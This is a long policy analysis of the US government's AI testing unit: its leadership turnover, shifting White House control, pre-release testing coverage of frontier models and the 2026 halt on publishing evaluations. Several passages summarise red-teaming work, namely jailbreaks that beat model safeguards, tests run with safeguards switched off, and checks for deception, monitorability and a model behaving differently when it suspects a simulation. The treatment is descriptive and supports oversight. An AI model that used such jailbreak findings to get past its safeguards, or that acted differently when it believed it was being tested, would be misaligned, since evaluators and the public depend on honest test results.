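The Post's version explains more, because a dispute between the administration and Burns's last employer is an obvious reason for officials to abandon a candidate they had just chosen. The department's account doesn't explain why they did. The two versions could both be partly true, since a department can choose a replacement after the White House objects to its first choice. No official has publicly confirmed the Post's explanation, and its weakest point is that Burns's career was public knowledge when the department selected him.

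Officials could have defended the removal on ordinary conflict-of-interest grounds, but they did not do so in public. Burns would have been testing the models of two former employers and their competitors, and giving up shares removes a financial interest but not friendships or loyalties. Future candidates are likely to conclude that experience at a leading AI company can disqualify them. This is awkward for the unit, because the Action Plan called for it to recruit leading researchers, and such companies employ many of the people who understand frontier models best.

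Neither of Burns's former employers is known to have complained. On 5 May, 12 days after Mitchell's article, CAISI announced its agreements with three new companies. Twelve days is too short to negotiate three such agreements from scratch, so staff below the director had presumably been talking to the companies for weeks or months, and kept doing so while the department replaced the director.

### Chris Fall's three months

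Burns's successor, Chris Fall, was a science administrator with a doctorate in neuroscience. He had spent years at the Office of Naval Research and directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), he then worked for three years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, before advising the deputy secretary of commerce. Unlike Burns, he came from within the Commerce Department, which ran CAISI. He knew how federal science agencies work, but his published career history did not include building AI models.

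Fall began announcing agreements almost immediately. He said those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would help "scale our work in the public interest at a critical moment". In June, after the government had blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, Fall was behind discussions with senior Anthropic executives about restoring access to them, according to a Politico report relayed by Financial Express.

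Those talks are the best evidence that a company could still reach the head of CAISI when its relations with the rest of the government were at their worst. Anthropic's contacts elsewhere in the government had been less reliable. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had helped "reopen lines of communication" with the company, which implies that they had at least partly closed. Wiles had been receptive to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's concerns about what Mythos might do to the financial sector. No comparable report describes Anthropic losing touch with CAISI.

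But the talks also put Fall in an uncomfortable position. He was responsible for testing Anthropic's models with the company's consent, and he was now discussing with it how to escape a restriction his own department had imposed. Executives in that situation would find it hard to treat him as a neutral scientist, however carefully he behaved.

By July CAISI's place in the government looked uncertain. The White House launched a programme called Gold Eagle to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. NDTV noted that CAISI was not among the named participants and took this as a sign that officials were sidelining it. The evidence is ambiguous, because the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, was a participant.

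Fall resigned that month. The Daily Signal's *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (2026) reported the resignation on 20 July, citing two unnamed sources and a department spokesperson. Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns* reported that the department gave no reason, a Trump spokesperson declined to comment, and reporters could not immediately reach Fall.

According to Bennet, a department official later indicated that everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was interim. That is hard to reconcile with the department's April announcement, which called Fall "the next Director" and did not mention a temporary term. Bennet also reported that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, had spent recent weeks assessing candidates for the permanent post. If so, the department was looking for a successor before it confirmed Fall's departure, which partly supports the official's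 account.

No company is known to have reported a cancelled test after Fall left. OpenAI came closest to a public complaint when it asked for more support for the unit, which it had done by August, according to the Associated Press. The request suggests that OpenAI found the unit's service useful but inadequate. It is not known whether the change of director contributed to the request.

### An acting director and two White House managers

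Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, was already Fall's superior. A department spokesperson told The Daily Signal that he would "continue to oversee CAISI" and serve as its acting director. He therefore held both the director's job and the job of supervising it, while also running the rest of NIST, whose research ranges from buildings to quantum physics. He still held both jobs on 8 November, when the Associated Press reported that the unit had no permanent leader. The vacancy had by then lasted 111 days, longer than Fall's term.

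Raman may not have been the only person in charge. The Information, a technology news site, reported on 12 October that six months earlier Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the unit. They were Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A Reuters story on CNA attributed this to an unnamed senior Commerce official. The invitation would therefore date from April, the month in which Burns and Fall changed places.

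Kratsios was a natural choice because he had helped write the Action Plan, from which CAISI took its instructions. Cairncross's interest was cybersecurity. In June Axios reported that he was holding technical meetings in Washington and had clashed with Bessent. A tracker entry by The Standing, *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), lists Cairncross among the officials who told CAISI that month to stop publishing evaluations. The tracker is a weaker source than the news agencies, but its claim would be consistent with his already having a share in managing the unit.

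Officials did not announce the co-management when it began, so a company negotiating with CAISI in the spring of 2026 may not have known who could approve its terms. The White House's AI staff was also changing. Sacks gave up his AI post in March to join the president's council of outside science advisers. Sriram Krishnan, the senior policy adviser who had worked alongside him, planned to leave by the end of June. Axios reported that Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was continuing their work, but nobody had taken Sacks's title when Fall resigned.

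Companies had spent a year getting to know Sacks and Krishnan, so losing them probably hurt the companies' political access more than testing, which depended on CAISI's staff. The Associated Press reported in November that people had left CAISI, but it did not say how many or name them, so it is unclear whether they included scientists or were only the two directors. Losing scientists would matter more, because an acting director can sign papers for several months but cannot run the tests himself.

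### The second renaming and the plan to move officials

The new vocabulary appeared on NIST's website within a day of Trump's lunch with technology executives on 29 September 2026. *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's general page on AI research, dates from well before the term came into official use. NIST last modified the page on 30 September, and it now describes the agency's "super intelligence efforts" in driving research and setting standards. Some of its links still lead to addresses containing "artificial-intelligence".

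CAISI had become CAISSI by 12 October. The 2025 name change came with a new list of tasks from Lutnick. The 2026 change brought no comparable statement of a new mission, although the title now puts "Innovation" ahead of "Standards". Some in the industry took up the president's term. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* carried a headline about Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, backing a "SpaceXSI" rebrand. No company is known to have reported that the new name changed how its models are tested.

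The Super Intelligence Force was a more substantial change. Trump announced it on 4 October, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its other leaders were Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Trump did not name Kratsios or Cairncross as leaders. The Force reports directly to Trump and Wiles. Trump assigned it to coordinate the government's engagement with AI companies and other groups, which overlaps with CAISSI's role as industry's primary point of contact.

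Eight days later, The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Its source, a White House official, attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and argued that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions. Reuters' account of the report, carried by CNA, did not name the three officials. The White House and the Commerce Department could not be reached for immediate comment.

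The two unnamed officials told The Information different parts of the story, each of which suited the official's employer. The Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the White House to get involved, while the White House official presented the next step as a remedy for Commerce's failings. They agreed that people outside the Commerce Department had gained a say in managing the unit.

It is unclear whether the three officials had moved by November. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the three reported "informally" to a White House office, which suggests that they kept their Commerce Department jobs but answered to someone else in practice. The White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about CAISI.

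Critics told the Associated Press that the arrangement might politicise the testers' work, with officials altering or muting findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argued for leaving such policy to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, thought the appointments of Clayton and Michael were part of an effort to treat model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy. He thought this pushed consumer protection, privacy and civil rights into the background.

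Others argued that a place near the president could bring the unit prominence and perhaps money. They have a point, since CAISI could require little of other agencies from inside NIST. An office whose chiefs sit near the president's advisers is more likely to hear about a decision in time to influence it. The Associated Press did not report any increase in funding or identify any findings altered by officials.

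The argument about independence can also overstate how independent the unit was before. Unlike the Federal Reserve, it never had legal independence, and the Commerce Secretary, a member of Trump's cabinet, could always give it orders. Its distance from politics came from custom and from NIST's reputation as a measurement agency whose scientists report what they find. Moving senior staff would weaken that custom without changing a statute or a memorandum. Congress would keep some influence over the new managers, since Kratsios and Cairncross both hold posts that require Senate confirmation.

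The new arrangement would change who hears about a company's unreleased models. Testers previously reported to measurement scientists, who had no part in deciding whether the government would restrict a company or buy from it. Now the testers' managers would help make the administration's AI policy. A company that wanted a quick decision from people with authority might welcome this, while another might start sending its models later and with fewer details. None of the five companies with agreements is known to have publicly objected to the October plan or withheld a model because of it.

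## Which models governments tested before release

Checking who tested each model before its release shows whether testing continued after each change of leader. The public record is fullest for two models from late 2024, which American and British testers examined in the last months of Biden's presidency and then described in detail.

### The joint tests of late 2024

US AISI and UK AISI tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024. They also tested o1, a model OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, ahead of its release on 5 December. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), the Claude results were the first the two institutes had shared from parallel testing.

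Each institute ran its own tests, although they called the tests joint. They worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings, according to their technical report on Claude (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). That report covers biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. Their report on o1 covers the same subjects except safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the model came out, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and they did the same for OpenAI.

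NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* lists experts from other agencies who helped US AISI test the model. They came from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for the cyber tests, and from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security for the biology tests. The cyber experts read transcripts of the model's attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were.

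For each model, staff first tried early versions of the tests on a small development set of tasks. They checked the results by hand for faults that might make the model seem weaker than it was, and adjusted their instructions and software. Then they ran the full set. With o1, some faults remained after the full run, so they returned to the development set and ran everything again. The early version of o1 that OpenAI supplied often made mistakes when it called software tools or formatted its output, so staff wrote simple routines to help it recover.

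In many of the tests, the model acted as an agent. The testers' software sent it a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps taken so far. The model replied with a command, which the software ran in an isolated environment before adding the output to the record. This repeated until the model finished the task or reached the step limit.

To test cyber skills, US AISI used Cybench, a public collection of 40 challenges from four professional-level hacking competitions. Each challenge requires the model to break into or decode something to obtain a hidden piece of text called a flag. Human teams had solved some challenges in under ten minutes and needed many hours for others, which gave the testers a scale of difficulty. The model had ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of which were privately developed,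 and outside experts had graded them by difficulty. Private challenges are useful because a model's training data may include solutions to public ones.

The main score was Pass@10, the share of challenges that the model solved at least once in ten attempts. An attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked and can keep trying, so one failed attempt matters little. A model with a one in ten chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of solving it at least once in ten. On Cybench, o1 scored 45% by this measure and 35% when US AISI averaged over single attempts.

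In biology, US AISI used LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions on practical research tasks, and compared the model's answers with those of human experts. It also tested the model with bioinformatics software. UK AISI withheld its biology findings. For software and AI development, US AISI asked the model to improve the quality or speed of other machine learning models, and scored the results from 0% (no improvement) to 100% (the best that humans had achieved). To test Claude's safeguards, US AISI used publicly known jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to bypass a model's refusals, and UK AISI also used some that were not public.

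The institutes compared each new model with others that the public could already use, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, to see how much a release would add to what a criminal could already get. The comparisons were imprecise, however. The reports give a standard error for each average score, which is about eight percentage points for a model that solves 45% of 40 challenges. Claude solved 13 of the 40 American challenges, one fewer than the best older model.

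Both reports warn that the results do not indicate whether a model is safe or appropriate for release. The testers had a "limited period of access", spent much less than it would cost to have people do the same tasks, and expected users to find better techniques later. The versions they tested also differed from the final products. For example, their version of o1 lacked some protections that OpenAI planned to add before release.

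### What counts as evidence of a test

No later test by the two governments has a public description as full as these, so the evidence for other models comes from institute web pages, system cards, official letters and press reports. The table below labels each release "confirmed", "denied" or "unreported". "Confirmed" means the company or a testing body has publicly stated that government testers had the model, or an early version of it, before release. "Denied" means one of them has acknowledged that the testers did not. "Unreported" means the sources in the last column do not settle the question.

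This rule is lenient because it counts access as testing. For example, ChatGPT Agent counts as confirmed, although CAISI found its security flaws only after the release.

Many of the confirmations come from system cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, has separate headings for CAISI's and UK AISI's cyber evaluations. The published contents list of the July card for GPT-5.6 includes UK AISI's evaluations of alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and monitorability (whether overseers can detect misbehaviour from its reasoning and actions). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again reports UK AISI's work on both subjects. Its chapters on cyber capability and safeguards name only private organisations as outside testers, with no American government body among them.

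A government may have tested a model even if the card names no government tester. The company writes the card, and none of the agreements' published terms require it to mention government testers. Classified work may have to be left out. Testers can also ask the company not to mention their work, or choose not to disclose it themselves. UK AISI withheld the biology findings from its 2024 testing of Claude. If it had tested only for biology, the public might not have known about the test.

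A company publishes a card on release day and may leave out a test that is still under way. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September and changed it on 9, 22 and 29 September to correct scores, rewrite passages and add other models. A reader who looks up a card months later cannot assume that every line was there at launch, and should check the change log before treating a missing or newly added test as evidence of pre-release testing or its absence.

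American testing may also have continued without public reports. A senior US official told Politico in September 2026 that American policy was to review "every new frontier model that comes out" before foreign partners saw it. Kelly (2026) relayed the remark to British readers in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The official was anonymous and did not name CAISI or any particular model, so the remark is not enough to change any table entry from unreported to confirmed.

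Henry de Zoete, the director of UK AISI, told a parliamentary committee in a September 2026 letter that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release but had not had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. This is the only denial of access in the table. A British official also confirmed to Bloomberg that the White House had asked to review newer models before UK AISI did, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. It is not reported whether the companies complied or whether UK AISI tested the models released on 22 September before their release.

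Governments tested some models but may not have done so before release. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model at the time, which had been public since July. NIST described the exercise as a way to learn how to run joint tests, using benchmarks that the participants knew were too easy for current models. UK AISI also tested Claude Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* mentions this testing but doesn't make clear whether it began before the first customers had access.

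It is also unclear whether UK AISI tested a more recent model, GPT-6.2 Astra, before its release. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 1 December, describes tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. This suggests that OpenAI cooperated, since ordinary customers do not get such versions, but it could have provided them before or after release. GPT-6.2 Astra is not in the table because the abstract gives neither its release date nor the date of the test.

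The remaining confirmations come from the companies' own launch documents. When OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, it said both institutes had received a research version. According to Anthropic's system cards, both governments tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, both had early access to that model. Google reported giving UK AISI early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Accounts of what UK AISI saw of the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro are disputed, so the table counts it as unreported.

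### The releases, one by one

The table's 21 entries include prominent releases by Anthropic and OpenAI and a smaller number by Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, but leave out many minor versions. The joint report on Claude gives the release date as 10 October 2024 in one line and 22 October elsewhere. The later date is correct, since it matches NIST's summary and the model's version number.

| Release | Date | US body | UK AISI | Source |
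|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 20 June 2024 | Unreported | Confirmed | MeriTalk |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 23 July 2024 | Unreported | Unreported | NIST |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 12 September 2024 | Confirmed | Confirmed | OpenAI's launch announcement |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 22 October 2024 | Confirmed | Confirmed | US AISI and UK AISI |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 5 December 2024 | Confirmed | Confirmed | US AISI and UK AISI |
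| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | Unreported | Unreported | None |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | Confirmed | Confirmed | Anthropic's system card |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | Unreported | Unreported | Disputed accounts |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 5 April 2025 | Unreported | Unreported | None |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | Confirmed | Confirmed | Anthropic's system card |
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | 17 July 2025 | Confirmed | Confirmed | OpenAI's own account |
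| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | Confirmed | Confirmed | OpenAI's system card |
| MAI-1-preview (Microsoft) | 28 August 2025 | Unreported | Unreported | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | Unreported | Confirmed | Google's launch announcement |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, to selected users | Unreported | Unreported | Digital Watch |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | Confirmed | Confirmed | OpenAI |
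| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | July 2026 | Unreported | Confirmed | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | By September 2026, to selected US organisations | Unreported | Denied | Mint |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September 2026 | Unreported | Confirmed | OpenAI; Mint |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | Unreported | Unreported | Kelly |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 22 September 2026 | Unreported | Unreported | Kelly |

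The American cell for the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet stays unreported, since receiving UK AISI's results is different from testing the model.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of releases that a body tested beforehand. It has to be a range because the testing status of many releases is unreported. The low figure counts unreported releases as untested, and the high figure counts them as tested. For example, if testing is confirmed for six of ten releases, denied for one and unreported for three, coverage is between 60% and 90%.

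The next table applies this to the periods between American transitions. Because testing comes before release, a model released in the same month as a change of director is counted in the period before the change. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview are therefore counted before Chris Fall's appointment in April 2026, and GPT-5.6 within his term.

| Period | Releases | US confirmed | US coverage | UK confirmed | UK coverage |
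|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 to Trump's inauguration, January 2025 | 5 | 3 | 60–100% | 4 | 80–100% |
| Inauguration to the creation of CAISI, June 2025 | 5 | 2 | 40–100% | 2 | 40–100% |
| CAISI before Fall, to April 2026 | 6 | 3 | 50–100% | 4 | 67–100% |
| Fall's term, to July 2026 | 1 | 0 | 0–100% | 1 | 100% |
| After Fall, to the end of September 2026 | 4 | 0 | 0–100% | 1 | 25–75% |
| Whole period | 21 | 8 | 38–100% | 12 | 57–95% |

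The high figure for the American body stays at 100%, because neither it nor any company has acknowledged skipping one of these models. The ranges therefore show where confirmation became scarcer, but cannot prove that American testing fell after any transition.

The low figure dropped from 60% to 40% after Trump took office because three of the five releases in that period came from xAI, Google and Meta, which had no testing agreement with the American body. Among companies with an agreement, all three releases between the signing of the memoranda and the inauguration are confirmed as tested, as are both of Anthropic's between the inauguration and June 2025. After the institute became CAISI, three of the next four are confirmed, all but Claude Mythos Preview. The change of president and the new name therefore caused no visible gap in the government's access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

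No American government testing is confirmed for the five models in the table released after April 2026, though all came from companies with agreements. Testing may have stopped, or the companies may have stopped reporting it. The second explanation looks more likely for OpenAI. Its Astra card still credited UK AISI, but CAISI, which had its own heading in the GPT-5.5 card, was missing from the chapters where it would have belonged. Between the two cards, officials had told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations, according to the tracker The Standing. The official who spoke to Politico also claimed that the government reviewed every new frontier model. Neither piece of evidence is strong, and even together they don't show whether the testers in Fall's old unit did the reviewing.

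Only Britain's high coverage figure clearly fell, dropping to 75% in the last period because of Claude Mythos 5.1. Fall's resignation and Andy Burnham's arrival as prime minister both came before that period began, but neither ended British access, as UK AISI still tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September.

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as a release. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, the company's index of its system cards, has eight recent entries that are missing from the table, including a cyber version of GPT-6, an image generator and an October update to GPT-6 Sol and Luna. If all eight counted and their status were unknown, the range for British coverage after Fall would widen from 25–75% to 8–92%. An image generator may not need a government test for weapons knowledge, and an update to an existing model may change little. But "major new model" is undefined,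 so there is no official list to count against.

A confirmed cell can also represent very different amounts of testing. In 2024 the institutes set Claude separate challenges in four fields. By 2026 UK AISI was also using cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. According to Digital Watch, one range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step intrusion into a company's network, but it has no active defenders. UK AISI designed another, Zero Energy, without planting any way to break in, so the model has to find a real weakness.

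UK AISI also tested whether GPT-6 Astra would do harm without being asked. Testers gave it hard cybersecurity challenges and watched whether it attacked targets outside the permitted scope. Other language models simulated the results of its commands, so it could not reach any real system. The 2024 tests did not try to measure unprompted harm. A weakness of the new test is that a model may act differently if it suspects a simulation. The table counts this test and the 2024 Claude test once each.

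### Lead time

Lead time is the number of days between the testers' first access to a model and its release. Neither government has published a first-access date for any release in the table, and the companies' accounts do not give one either. The two joint reports mention only a "limited period". Outsiders therefore cannot calculate exact lead times or tell whether they shortened after a transition.

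US AISI signed its memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024. If its access began no earlier than that, it had at most 14 days to test o1-preview before release, 54 days for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 98 days for o1. The true figures could be far lower. They could also be higher if a company let the testers in before signing, though that would have been unusual for a model it had not announced. These limits do not apply to UK AISI, which was already testing Anthropic's models in June.

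Companies can disclose how long outside testers had with a model. OpenAI reports in the Astra card that Apollo Research, a private group that looks for deception in AI models, had three days with a near-final version, including two with high-volume access to its visible reasoning. Apollo warned that the short window was one reason not to take low rates of misbehaviour as strong evidence about the model. If companies also published how long government testers had, readers could take that into account when judging the results.

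A single access date may not be enough. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), which summarizes OpenAI's account of its work with the two governments, describes repeated rounds in which testers probed a product, OpenAI strengthened it and the testers tried again. In such an arrangement, testers might get an early version 60 days before release and the final version two days before. Counting from first access would give a lead time of 60 days, which overstates how long they had with the model that customers received. The date of access to the near-final version would be at least as useful as the date of first access.

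Lead time can also shrink while coverage stays the same. Suppose a company sets aside 30 days for outside testing, and American officials take the first 20 before UK AISI may start. UK AISI still tests the model before release, so its cell is marked confirmed, but it has ten days instead of 30. With no published dates, outsiders would not see the change.

### More than 40 evaluations

The American government has not listed the models it tested, but NIST announced on 5 May 2026 that there had been "more than 40" evaluations. That total shows that the testing unit had been active, and NIST's mention of unreleased models means that at least some companies were still granting early access after the change of president, the unit's change of name, or both.

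The total does not show how many models CAISI tested before release. The word "such" follows a sentence about evaluations before release, assessments after it and "other research", so the total may include all three. NIST also did not explain what it counts as one evaluation. The 2024 Claude test covered four subjects, so it could count as one evaluation or four. A total of 40 could mean eight models with five evaluations each or 40 models with one each. The table confirms American access to eight releases by that date, which fits either possibility.

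The figure doesn't show a trend, because NIST published no earlier total for comparison. It is also unclear when the count begins. If it begins with the memoranda of August 2024, the average is about two evaluations a month over 20 months, and the testers could have done most of the work either before or after Biden left office. If it covers only the 11 months since US AISI became CAISI, the average is between three and four a month. NIST could settle much of this without disclosing any results by publishing the names of the released models on its list and the dates its staff first used them.

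## What happened to the test results

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but outsiders had read very few of the results. Companies need the findings to fix their models, and other government agencies need them to prepare defences. Publishing the findings lets everyone else judge how good the testing is. In June 2026 White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing. Companies and agencies apparently kept receiving findings, but most of the evidence for this comes from anonymous sources.

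### Feedback to the companies

Feedback helps a company most before release, when engineers can still change a model without disrupting customers. Anthropic and OpenAI received the institutes' findings before release in late 2024, but the published reports cover the models' scores rather than any changes the companies made.

The best record of repairs dates from September 2025, when NIST, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work together. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* presented the work as a task from Trump's AI Action Plan, intended to protect the private sector from security risks such as malicious hackers. CyberScoop reported that the institutes had studied ChatGPT's cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, and that OpenAI had since extended the partnership to newer products, including agents.

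The clearest case in OpenAI's account is the pair of flaws in ChatGPT Agent that the company fixed within one business day of CAISI's report. UK AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop people using OpenAI's products to make biological weapons. According to BrainAI Pro, UK AISI staff had been attacking those safeguards weekly since May 2025, with tools that OpenAI does not give the public. The work covered ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and began about two months before the first of them came out. Weekly testing lets testers check whether a repair worked soon after engineers make it, which a single report at the end would not allow.

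According to Anthropic, testers who were given early versions of its filters found a general way to get past them, and the company redesigned part of the system instead of blocking only that method.

These accounts are clearly biased, because the companies wrote about faults they had already repaired and had little reason to publicise advice they ignored. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted that government testers had beaten protections built by the companies' own staff. Because these admissions are unflattering, the accounts are good evidence that the companies received real feedback in CAISI's first months under its new name.

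Evidence from after June 2026 is thinner. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites two sources who said that CAISI's testing was continuing. It also notes that companies' system cards describe faults found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI, and concludes that American testing has little influence on what happens to a model. The difference may partly reflect where companies report faults, since OpenAI used a separate post to describe the two flaws CAISI found. But a company that had fixed a serious fault on CAISI's advice in 2026 could have said so without giving details, and no such case is known.

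Trump's June order also created a second source of test results, with a different rule for sharing them. It directed three agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote in a letter to the White House that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides when it is appropriate to share those assessments with developers (Budd 2026, which quotes the order). The rule does not apply to tests under the companies' agreements with CAISI. But if officials moved cyber testing from CAISI to the new process, a developer might submit a model and learn little about what the testers found.

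### Sharing with other agencies

CAISI's main channel to the rest of the government was the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce. Its first members came from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health. In May 2026, NIST said that evaluators across the government give feedback through the taskforce.

The taskforce provides expertise that a small testing unit lacks. If CAISI's staff find that a model gives unusually good advice on one step in growing a pathogen, they can measure how often it does so, but they may not know whether that step is the one that defeats most would-be attackers. A specialist at another agency may know, and the answer determines how worried the government should be. The specialist can also suggest a better question for testing the next model. NIST did not specify whether the experts' feedback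 goes to CAISI, the developer or both.

No official is known to have closed this channel. In June 2026, people familiar with CAISI told the Wall Street Journal that it was still evaluating models internally and coordinating with other agencies. The same report noted that a White House national security memo from that month named security officials in its section on AI threats but left out CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) were in charge of the classified process, and they only had to consult NIST, CAISI's parent. The NSA and CISA had contributed experts to the 2024 tests, which US AISI ran. Under the order they would run tests themselves, and CAISI might have to ask them for results.

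### The order to stop publishing

The fullest account of the halt is a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June 2026, reprinted by the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Unnamed sources told the Journal that officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had instructed CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out Trump's order, then a week old.

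Sources give different reasons for the halt. The immediate reason was to carry out the order, and the background was alarm over models such as Anthropic's Mythos that can conduct cyberattacks. But some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. They were annoyed with him and thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Both explanations could be true, since an official who sincerely worries about leaks may also want to be in charge of preventing them.

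In a statement to the newspaper, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the halt. She praised Cairncross and said that the whole administration was "working closely together".

Officials had already made CAISI take down its announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer dates the removal to May and reports that the Commerce Department did not explain it. The newspaper's sources said the instruction came from the White House and linked it to the unfinished executive order. That would explain a removal in May, but not why the page stayed down after Trump signed the order on 2 June. The terms are still known because people copied the text on the day it appeared.

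Removing the web page did not in itself end the agreements, and none of the three companies is known to have withdrawn. But it left no official description of the terms, less than four weeks after CAISI published the page. This would have made it harder to contradict a company that later denied promising early access.

OpenAI defended CAISI. In early June it published a policy blueprint asking for the unit to have more resources and responsibilities, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that CAISI could carry out sophisticated tests and had relationships with the leading companies. OpenAI also talked to administration officials about preserving the unit's power, according to Hindustan Times. The company had an interest in this because it already knew CAISI as a tester, and analysts told the newspaper that the order's process could upset release plans if national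 security officials judged a model risky. The reported arguments concern CAISI's money, skill and authority, and don't show that OpenAI asked for the public reports to resume.

### What CAISI published afterwards

The halt was incomplete. On 17 July 2026 CAISI (2026) published a full 21-page report, finished nine days earlier, on the open-weight Chinese model GLM-5.2. CAISI estimated that the model's general abilities matched those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months before it, and that its cyber abilities matched those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. It also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models.

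Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a week before. One of the tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. On The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

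CAISI and UK AISI did not name those American models. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, noted the omission and reported that the unnamed models averaged 76.2%, while Kimi K3 scored 32.2%. The GLM-5.2 assessment had named GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 the week before. Outsiders can rerun ExploitBench on Kimi K3 to check its score, but they cannot check the American average without knowing which models it includes.

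The Kimi K3 assessment nevertheless contains some of the best official evidence that companies were still cooperating, because the testers ran the American models with their system-level safeguards disabled. At least one of the two governments must have had unusual access at some point, but the report does not show which. The testers also included results from earlier work, so some of the scores could date from before the halt.

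CAISI last updated the Kimi K3 page on 12 August, and it appears to have published no assessments since. The Associated Press was therefore right in November that publication had stopped, although its account omits the two assessments published in July. Nobody has publicly explained why officials allowed those two. Officials may have exempted Chinese models or approved each report separately. If the halt was meant to last only while the administration carried out the June order, one might have expected publication to resume after the White House finished its testing framework in August.

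The halt took away less information about American models than it seems to, because the government had long left most results from companies' voluntary tests unpublished. NIST's fullest reports on named American models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, came out before Trump took office. The assessments it issued under his administration were mainly of Chinese models. In September 2025, for example, NIST reported that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. It also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

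### Questions from Congress

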